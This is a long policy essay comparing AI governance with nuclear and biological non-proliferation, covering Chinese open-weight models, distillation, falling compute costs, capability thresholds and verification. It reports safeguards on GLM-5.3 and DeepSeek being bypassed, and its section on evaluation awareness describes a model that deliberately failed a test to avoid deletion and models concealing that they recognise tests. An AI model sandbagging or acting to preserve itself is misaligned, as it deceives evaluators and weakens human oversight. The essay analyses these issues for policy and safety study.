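According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit security flaws. It considered the model capable enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed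 against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but British government testers at AISI had a similar experience with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by asking again.

Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. In *Red Lines* (2026), the think tank CNAS counted at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models before release, but as of August it reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

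### American users and Chinese rules

The two chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies chose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays a finding that an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. Airbnb runs it on American infrastructure and has never paid a Chinese developer for it.

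Moolenaar and Garbarino compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI to the case of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect AI models to be harder to deal with, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

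The chairmen are right that copies of a model are hard to trace. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but nobody keeps a register of what people have built from a downloaded file. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on dependence, because China cannot switch off a model that Airbnb runs on American servers. It can only withhold the next version or charge for it. The chairmen point out that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

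China may also restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreign customers use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. One stated aim is to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes outright bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

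China's draft exempts any technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This is sensible, since customs officers cannot control a file that other people already have. The American rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department has since dropped, also covered only unpublished weights. Both governments therefore tried to control models before release, while control was still possible. China promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, and the effect of its rules will depend largely on whether officials ever refuse such a licence. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

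### Distillation

Even if a company keeps its model's weights private, another developer can copy part of the model's ability through distillation. The developer sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because they show how to reach a result as well as the result itself. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

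In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If a typical answer ran to 1,000 tokens at a price of $25 per million tokens, the bill would have been

16,000,000 × 1,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $400,000

which is very little beside the cost of training a leading model. A company can detect suspicious accounts and close them while the copying is under way, so distillation is easier to interrupt than the spread of published weights. But it cannot get back the answers it has already sold.

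Distillation was one subject of the two committees' inquiry, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. That is hard to verify from outside, and the chairmen had a political case to make. DeepSeek and others have also published original methods that anyone can examine. Stricter checks on accounts would widen the gap between American and Chinese models if Chinese developers depend on answers from American ones, but if they mostly don't, the checks would inconvenience honest customers and change little.

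### The falling cost of training

Even if a company protected its papers, staff, weights and accounts perfectly, competitors would still catch up with what it can do today, because better designs, cleaner data and improved training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, using models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was roughly five to fourteen months.

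At a threefold fall each year, a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take, three years later,

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The original run used ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the later one used well below it. The compute needed would have dropped below the threshold after about two years and one month. This would take nearly four years if the compute halves every fourteen months, and less than a year and a half if it halves every five months.

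The change is just as large in money and chips. The first run needs about 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100, which costs about $140 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The later run costs about $5 million. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips sets a limit of about 760 H100s. With that many chips, the first run would take more than ten years and the later one less than five months. A limit that looks strict today will therefore stop being strict for today's models unless officials keep lowering it.

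Figures that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show the same trend in actual models. The score combines results from many tests.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

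DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, beat it with about a sixth of the compute. This is consistent with the compute needed to reach a given capability falling nearly threefold a year. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4 within seven months on about 1/86 of the compute. That comparison probably exaggerates the trend. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. If Moonshot distilled other models, the figure for Kimi K2.5 also leaves out the compute used to train them.

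Even so, the threshold example has already happened. Kimi K2.5 falls below the European compute threshold, although it is much more capable than GPT-4, which is above it. The European Commission can still designate such a model individually, but it is then judging the model's ability instead of relying on compute.

### How far open models trail

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones reflects the combined effect of all these routes. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models because it counts a near tie as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025,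 was three months, so open models have not been steadily closing the gap.

Other estimates are longer. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It later found Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open models benefit more from this, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability.

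Governments worry most about hacking, where open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about half a year. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reached the estimate in its title by applying Epoch AI's own measure to GLM-5.3 in October. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

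All these figures measure the lag from a model's public release, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. The time from creation to free download is therefore longer than the measured lag, but still very short by nuclear standards. Even with excellent spies, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb.

### The case against a non-proliferation approach

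Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argued in a June 2025 essay for AI Frontiers that non-proliferation is the wrong frame for AI because of how it spreads. They reasoned that a trained model is software and that its makers earn money by distributing it as widely as possible. They also compared the uses of the two technologies. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so the world can restrict nuclear technology without giving up much. AI has uses in almost every industry, so restricting it would mean giving up more and would give anyone denied access a strong reason to develop substitutes.

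Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls can delay competitors, and think governments should consider how to use that time. They would put more effort into standards for safe use, following the example of the bodies that regulate medicines and civil aviation. They allow that AI would become all-or-nothing, as nuclear weapons are, if superintelligence gave the first country to build it a lasting advantage, but they regard this idea as unproven.

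The events of 2026 support their argument about finished models. They are less persuasive when they play down the danger by comparing AI with physics doctorates, which also help countries build weapons but aren't regulated like weapons. A doctorate takes years and trains one person, whereas a million people can download the same model in a week. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) also contrasts fission's rare materials with the low cost of spreading model weights, but concludes that governments need faster controls, including export controls on sensitive capabilities.

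### What a delay is worth

People who favour compute controls can accept nearly everything Kahn and Horowitz say about copying and still disagree about what follows. They can point out that a better training method lets a small developer reach last year's level but also lets a large one go further, so whoever has 27 times as much compute keeps the advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown described both effects in 2023. The advantage is reassuring only if safety depends on who is ahead, as it may when defenders use the best models to look for weaknesses before attackers do. It doesn't help where a fixed level of ability is enough to cause the harm. For example, a model that can guide someone through making a known pathogen will be just as dangerous after better models appear.

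A downloaded model also needs chips to run on. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of 13 H100s, so in practice an operator would use two eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them costs $32 an hour, which a small firm or a criminal gang could easily afford. But if the two servers can run 200 AI agents at once, running 100,000 agents takes 8,000 chips. Chip controls could therefore restrain a government that wants AI to do the work of a large research institute or an army of hackers, if it cannot rent the chips or make its own.

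They would do little to prevent a single break-in. An attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out how to attack people still waiting for the update, using about $1,000 of compute.

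The best argument for controls is that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic created such a delay in April 2026 by giving only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to anyone.

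Such a head start works only if the right people get the model first and repair the flaws they find, and users then install the repairs. The Firefox experiment shows that the last step can fail because the published repair reveals the flaw. Some damage has already occurred. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

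Experts disagree about how well cyber defenders are coping. So many critical flaws came to light in October that some called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) took reports of exhausted response teams as a sign that the system was working, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told The Next Web that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 while under attack. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang does.

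Papadatos has the stronger argument about hospitals. Half a year is useful to a browser maker that can update 200 million users over the internet, but much less useful to a hospital with old equipment and two technicians. It would be far too short to prepare for a pandemic, since governments need years to build vaccine factories and stockpile masks.

### A downloaded model and a published genome

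Biologists have long had to decide whether to publish information they cannot take back. The 2012 bird flu papers and the genetic sequences of many viruses are permanently public, but a reader still needs a laboratory and tacit knowledge to make a virus from them.

Someone who downloads a model's weights has the working product and needs only hardware to run it. For harm done on computers, such as fraud or hacking, the only other obstacle is the target's defences. A model is less dangerous than a pathogen in one respect, because a copy that nobody runs does nothing and the model does not normally spread by itself.

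Causing harm in the physical world may still require materials and skill. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not measurably help beginners complete the core tasks, which gives some reassurance about releasing models as capable as those of mid-2025. By January 2026, anyone could download such a model, Kimi K2.5, and remove its refusals at home. The trial is weaker evidence about newer models, and once those are released for download, nobody can recall them if a later trial finds that they do help beginners.

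## Telling peaceful from dangerous use

Most people who download an open-weight model want it for ordinary work, so a government that restricts such models to stop a few criminals also restricts everyone else. It could be more selective if it could tell dangerous uses from peaceful ones. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the ability to tell them apart also affects whether rival states can agree to limit a technology at all. They examined 24 military technologies, from machine guns to satellites, and split several into periods because the technology had changed.

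Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is high if the military and civilian versions look different, develop along separate paths, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. When distinguishability is low, a rival can cheat in plain view, and only close inspection will reveal it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon may learn secrets about many other weapons or products. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", because states need inspections that they cannot safely allow.

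| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology until 1970 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology until 1953 |
| High integration | Warships, aircraft, tanks | Biology since 1953, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970, drones since 2006 |

Rockets became easier to control once missiles and space launchers were easy to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets took off from large, well-known sites, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspectors. Peaceful and military uses of other space technology, meanwhile, became harder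 to separate. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one of them, the Soviets asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons.

The theory fits these cases well, but some of its other support is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong evidence for the dead zone, although states had little reason to limit them. They also rate chemical and biological technology identically. In both, peaceful and military uses are hard to distinguish, and the technology is little integrated into the armed forces but highly integrated into industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical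 companies were already used to regulation and had few secrets left that would help a competitor, while biotechnology firms had many and opposed inspections. This is plausible, but they had to study the negotiations to decide which outcome their theory should predict. Distinguishability and integration affect how difficult an agreement is, but they don't determine whether states will make one.

### Enrichment levels and their limits

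Vaynman and Volpe rate peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, but Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and consider this a main reason why nuclear controls are a poor model for AI. They overstate the contrast with AI when they say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since Japan built the Rokkasho plant to make fuel for power stations. But they are partly right, because a reactor can run without any plant that makes bomb material, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium.

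The disagreement over whether peaceful nuclear use can be told from dangerous use is largely about whether the observer is outside or inside the facility. From outside, an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel looks the same as one that makes bomb material. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often find a nuclear facility but usually could not determine what it was doing without inspection. According to Vaynman and Volpe, governments let inspectors in partly because nuclear technology has few uses, so a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's army or economy. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also recognized that inspections would reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb.

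Inspectors with access to a nuclear site can check uranium enrichment against an agreed limit. The 2015 agreement with Iran set that limit at 3.67 percent uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent or more. A reading above the agreed limit is a breach regardless of the government's intent. In early 2023, for example, inspectors at Iran's Fordow plant found particles enriched to 83.7 percent, and Iran had to explain them.

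This marker's weakness is that most enrichment work happens at low levels. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves seven in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 gives 20 percent, and removing only 27 more gives nearly 90 percent. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) uses this illustration and puts the three steps at about 70, 20 and 10 percent of the total effort.

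The physicist John Holdren makes the calculation more exact. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, measures effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend only on the starting material, the product and the waste. One kilogram of uranium at 93 percent requires 19.7 kg at 5 percent as feed. Producing that feed takes 7.29 SWU per kilogram, and enriching it the rest of the way takes another 58, so the share of the work already done at 5 percent is

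(19.7 × 7.29) ÷ (19.7 × 7.29 + 58.0) ≈ 0.71

The table applies the same method to other levels. The last column assumes a bomb that needs 25 kg of uranium at 93 percent.

| Enrichment level | Significance | Work already done | Work left for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit in the 2015 Iran deal | 64% | 1,800 SWU |
| 5% | Usual fuel for power reactors | 71% | 1,450 SWU |
| 20% | Start of highly enriched uranium | 90% | 490 SWU |
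| 60% | Iran's main highly enriched stock in 2025 | 97% | 130 SWU |

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran's centrifuges could do at least 60,000 separative work units of enrichment a year, according to estimates Holdren cites. In theory, they could have finished enriching the uranium for one bomb in nine days from 5 percent uranium, or in less than a day from 60 percent, although rearranging the machines would have taken longer. A heavier or less powerful bomb can also use 60 percent uranium without further enrichment.

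The 2015 Iran nuclear deal therefore limited the amount of material and the speed of enrichment as well as the enrichment level. Iran could keep about 200 kg of low-enriched uranium and run about 5,000 old centrifuges at its working enrichment plant. A bomb would have needed nearly 700 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, so Iran would have had to produce much more with slow machines while inspectors watched. These added limits made the enrichment level a useful marker of peaceful use.

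### The same culture for a vaccine or a weapon

Biology has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level for telling peaceful from dangerous use. A flask of anthrax bacteria is the same whether its owner plans to test a vaccine or attack a city, so the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents by their purpose. Defensive research also overlaps with weapons work at nearly every stage. Defensive researchers have to grow a pathogen, study how it infects and sometimes test how it spreads through the air, all of which a weapons programme also needs to do.

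The clearest signs of a biological weapons programme appear late. Vaynman and Volpe note that a few large programmes had recognisable features such as stockpiles of pathogens and vehicles to deliver them. Most were small and hidden within defensive research. An inspector who finds a bomb casing designed for germs has good evidence of intent, but by then the scientists have done most of the work. Enriched uranium gives an earlier warning because a country has to make it before it can build a bomb.

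Biology became harder to inspect without exposing trade secrets as its commercial uses grew. It had relatively few industrial uses in the first half of the twentieth century. After 1973, recombinant DNA gave companies many more reasons to work with living organisms, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Each new use made an inspection more likely to reveal a company's secrets. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which predates this growth, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but did not restrict research or production. Other countries could observe whether the weapons were used.

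### One model for the student and the attacker

An AI model is even harder to classify by inspection. The same weights can explain to a student how a nerve toxin works and help a poisoner who asks the same question. Klyman and Piliero note that no separate "mode" distinguishes peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. AI is also becoming more integrated into businesses and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect "insurmountable challenges" for agreements that limit military AI. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, and governments would fear what else that access revealed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap.

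*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same theory and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. It accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian work, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. States could also keep such training away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would learn less about military systems. Such projects would be harder to tell from civilian work if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less compute.

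Daley doubts that the uses can be separated so cleanly, because one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the military. He is probably right about today's developers, since they sell access to their strongest models, and the size of a training run doesn't show whether the result will be a better office assistant or something governments would want to stop. Inspectors can use scale to choose projects worth inspecting, but they would still have to examine what the model can do.

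Nobody has a settled way to judge whether an AI system is safe overall, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a stand-in for danger. According to the paper, an ideal agreement might require approval of a developer's detailed argument that a system is safe, but AI safety is still too poorly understood to negotiate over such arguments.

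### Thresholds set by the developers

AI companies have tried to measure dangerous abilities directly. They give a model questions that specialists find difficult, ask it to troubleshoot experiments, or have it attack simulated computer networks. Some also run trials to see whether it helps novices. They then compare the results with risk thresholds set in advance. In the framework OpenAI published in 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a *known* biological threat. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous *new* one. Crossing a threshold obliges the company to add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers and better protection for the weights.

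Companies have applied these thresholds cautiously. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping to make weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity, although it had no definite proof that the model could carry out a complete attack by itself. Outside testers also contribute evidence. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute drew on tests of more than 30 leading models. But the developer usually writes the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it.

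A list of controlled pathogens is much easier to apply than a capability threshold, and governments in the Australia Group, an informal export control club founded in 1985, can coordinate export licences for the listed materials. But lists have gaps. The American list, for example, omitted SARS. A capability threshold can cover a danger that nobody has listed, but someone has to design an experiment to detect it and decide how much help counts as "meaningful". That leaves more room for disagreement between competent testers than measuring uranium enrichment does, since competent laboratories will get nearly the same result from one sample.

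The enrichment table also suggests a reason to distrust a model just short of a threshold. Ordinary training has already given it most of what a dangerous model needs, including scientific knowledge and the ability to plan. A user with the weights may be able to supply the rest through cheap further training or by connecting the model to specialised software. Testers therefore need to know how far a model is from the threshold and how quickly someone could get it there. Inspectors can calculate both for uranium, but there is no accepted formula for AI.

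### Vetted users and watched conversations

Even if a model cannot be classified as peaceful or dangerous, a company can still try to distinguish between its users. Under graded access, the public gets a version that refuses risky requests, while vetted specialists get fuller help. OpenAI introduced such a scheme for security researchers when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. This resembles registering laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. Graded access lets defenders work without giving everyone the same help, but it excludes honest people who don't belong to an institution and does nothing to stop a malicious insider.

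Companies also monitor conversations. They can infer little about a person from one question about a toxin, but more from a long series about producing, drying and spreading it. Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent conversations. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100 million conversations are malicious, and that a filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag 950 malicious conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations will be malicious. A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms, but at some point a person has to read private conversations and guess at intent. An attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts.

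Safeguards against misuse have improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one model and several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours is still not long for a determined group, and these safeguards all stop working once a model's weights are public.

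Vaynman and Volpe similarly propose that governments restrict what states do with AI rather than which systems they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a propaganda campaign or a theft of trade secrets, but it is a poor way to deal with a pandemic.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring uranium does not change its enrichment, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. A model that did this in a test of dangerous abilities could score below a threshold it should have crossed.

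Models have become good at recognising tests. IAPS cites results from the AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The model recognised 80 percent of tests, up from 72 percent for the previous version, but its outputs mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Testers who rely on a model to mention its suspicion will therefore usually miss it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that more capable models will probably be better at concealing such awareness.

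A model may answer honestly even when it knows it is being tested. Testers can also train a model briefly on worked examples, which tends to bring out an ability it has been hiding, or look for signs of concealment in its internal activity. Even so, a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out an ability, whereas a high score proves that the model has it. This supports the developers' practice of adding safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger. It also means that reassuring results deserve particular suspicion, especially when a company wants to release the model.

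### Whether narrow models are easier to separate

Some AI models do only one kind of work, such as predicting protein shapes or writing DNA sequences, and their training data shows their purpose. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used this to set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the figure for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that future chips might detect risky biological data and block training on it outside controlled facilities, but engineers have yet to show that this would work reliably.

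Developers can also leave the most dangerous data out of training. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of life. Arc excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model handled such viruses poorly as a result. But Arc published the weights, and other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. Filtering the data made misuse harder but didn't prevent it, much like refusals in a general model.

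A narrow biological model is easy to recognise as a biological tool, but this does not make peaceful use easier to tell from dangerous use. A vaccine designer and someone trying to make a vaccine fail would both want to predict which mutations will let a virus escape immunity.

Models that design viral proteins are easier to govern on Vaynman and Volpe's other measure, integration, because few people outside laboratories need them. A government could require their users to register without disturbing schools, banks or software companies. The same requirement for a general assistant would affect more than a billion people. In this respect the riskiest biological models are closer to nuclear technology, which is also hard to classify from outside but has few enough users for close supervision to be acceptable.

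General models weaken this advantage. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that specialised AI tends to appear only where there is a market for it, while companies train general models to master all of science because that makes them more useful to paying customers. The models gain skills relevant to weapons as a by-product. A general model can also operate a specialised biological tool for someone who does not know how to use it, so restricting access to the tool helps most while its weights remain private.

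## Using different precedents for different stages of AI

Some writers match each kind of AI with its own precedent, because a rule that suits a specialised biological model may be unworkable for a general assistant. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers four earlier technologies (nuclear technology, genetic engineering, encryption and the internet) and concludes that the right model for governing AI depends on how AI turns out.

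Vermeer rates each technology on four characteristics: whether it poses serious security or safety risks, whether it is dual-use, whether newcomers face high barriers, and whether it depends on physical assets that governments can control. Vermeer rates nuclear technology as having all four. Genetic engineering is rated as having serious risks and controllable physical assets, but not high barriers or, more surprisingly, dual use.

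Vermeer's dual-use rating describes biotechnology policy at the time of Asilomar, as he explains in a footnote. He deliberately treats biological weapons as a separate subject, much as the organisers did in 1975, so the rating looks wrong in view of the Soviet weapons programme. His yes for physical assets refers to cell cultures and human subjects, and it is fair because the law regulates how scientists handle both. But it means less than it does for uranium, since neither is scarce and nobody can limit the number of dangerous cultures by counting them. The main difference between the nuclear and biotechnology precedents in his scheme is how hard it is for a newcomer to start.

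If dangerous AI stays expensive to build and depends on hardware that officials can monitor, Vermeer would borrow from nuclear governance, possibly including an "IAEA for AI" that also gives other countries a share of the benefits. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and accessible, he would look to genetic engineering, where respected bodies such as the US National Academies helped researchers turn shared worries into guidelines. This approach works only if researchers agree on the danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Vermeer points out that even many of the letter's signatories ignored it.

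An AI ability can move from Vermeer's expensive scenario to his cheap one within months. For example, a freely downloadable model with hacking ability comparable to Claude Mythos 5's appeared within five months. A government could reasonably treat training such a model as a nuclear-style problem and its later spread as a biological one.

### Language models as dual-use biology

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, think biology is a better precedent than nuclear science for language models in general. Both work at a research centre of France's atomic energy commission. Their main reason is that doing harm with nuclear science takes a government's effort and rare, internationally monitored materials, whereas language models are either open source or within reach of private companies and even individual researchers.

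The example of Alpaca, a model that a Stanford team built very cheaply in 2023, supports the comparison with biology less than it first appears to. The team started from LLaMA, which Meta had already trained at great expense, and taught it to follow instructions by using answers from an OpenAI model. Because only the adaptation was cheap, the comparison fits models already in circulation better than it fits the training of new ones.

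Grinbaum and Adomaitis then apply the rules for "dual use research of concern", the American term for experiments whose results someone could readily use to cause harm. A US advisory board listed seven categories of such experiments in 2007, and they closely resemble the seven outcomes in the policy of July 2026. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrite each category for language models. They replace experiments that weaken immunity with model development so rapid that it outpaces the tools for detecting machine-written text. Experiments that let a germ infect new species become models so cheap that new kinds of people can misuse them. Some of these translations are strained. Nearly any capable model would also fall into several categories, so the list would not help an official decide which projects to examine.

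Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that funding is the biggest obstacle. Reviews of gain-of-function research work mainly because the government pays for the experiments, whereas private investors pay for most AI development. Developers can also work in whichever country has the loosest rules. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still favour the label because it would show that politicians take the subject seriously. They also want independent testers to examine each model and developers to publish the results with it. But without grants to withhold, a government would need a law to make a reluctant company comply.

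### Borrowing parts of the nuclear system

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts possible controls by who enforces them and whether they apply while developers build a technology, while it spreads to others, or once people use it. The table lists some of the paper's historical examples.

| Stage | Professions and companies | National governments | International bodies |
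|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Asilomar | Biological Weapons Convention | IAEA, chemical weapons inspectors |
| Spread | Physicists' secrecy about fission in 1940 | NPT, Australia Group | The failed American plan of 1946 |
| Use | Professional standards | Pledges on first use of weapons of mass destruction | World Trade Organization |

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect professional norms like those of Asilomar to do little about the most powerful AI. Such norms hold when specialists agree on the aim and nobody can gain much money or power by ignoring them. Strict inspection of the leading powers has no clear precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Germ weapons had a substitute in nuclear ones. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against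 missiles, but the defences of the time hardly worked, and the United States left the treaty once better ones seemed possible. The claim that no such case exists is hard to refute, since anyone can call a weapon unimportant after states have given it up. It still counts against plans that start by asking Washington and Beijing to inspect each other's laboratories.

In their view, the arrangement with the strongest precedent is one they call NPT+. A few countries would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading further, and agree among themselves on norms for using it. In return, other countries would get economic benefits, as under the NPT, for instance by using the models over the internet without holding the weights. Officials would mainly watch what crosses borders, so the leading powers would not have to open their data centres to one another. Cheating would also matter less, because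 the tenth country to acquire a powerful weapon upsets the balance of power much less than the first.

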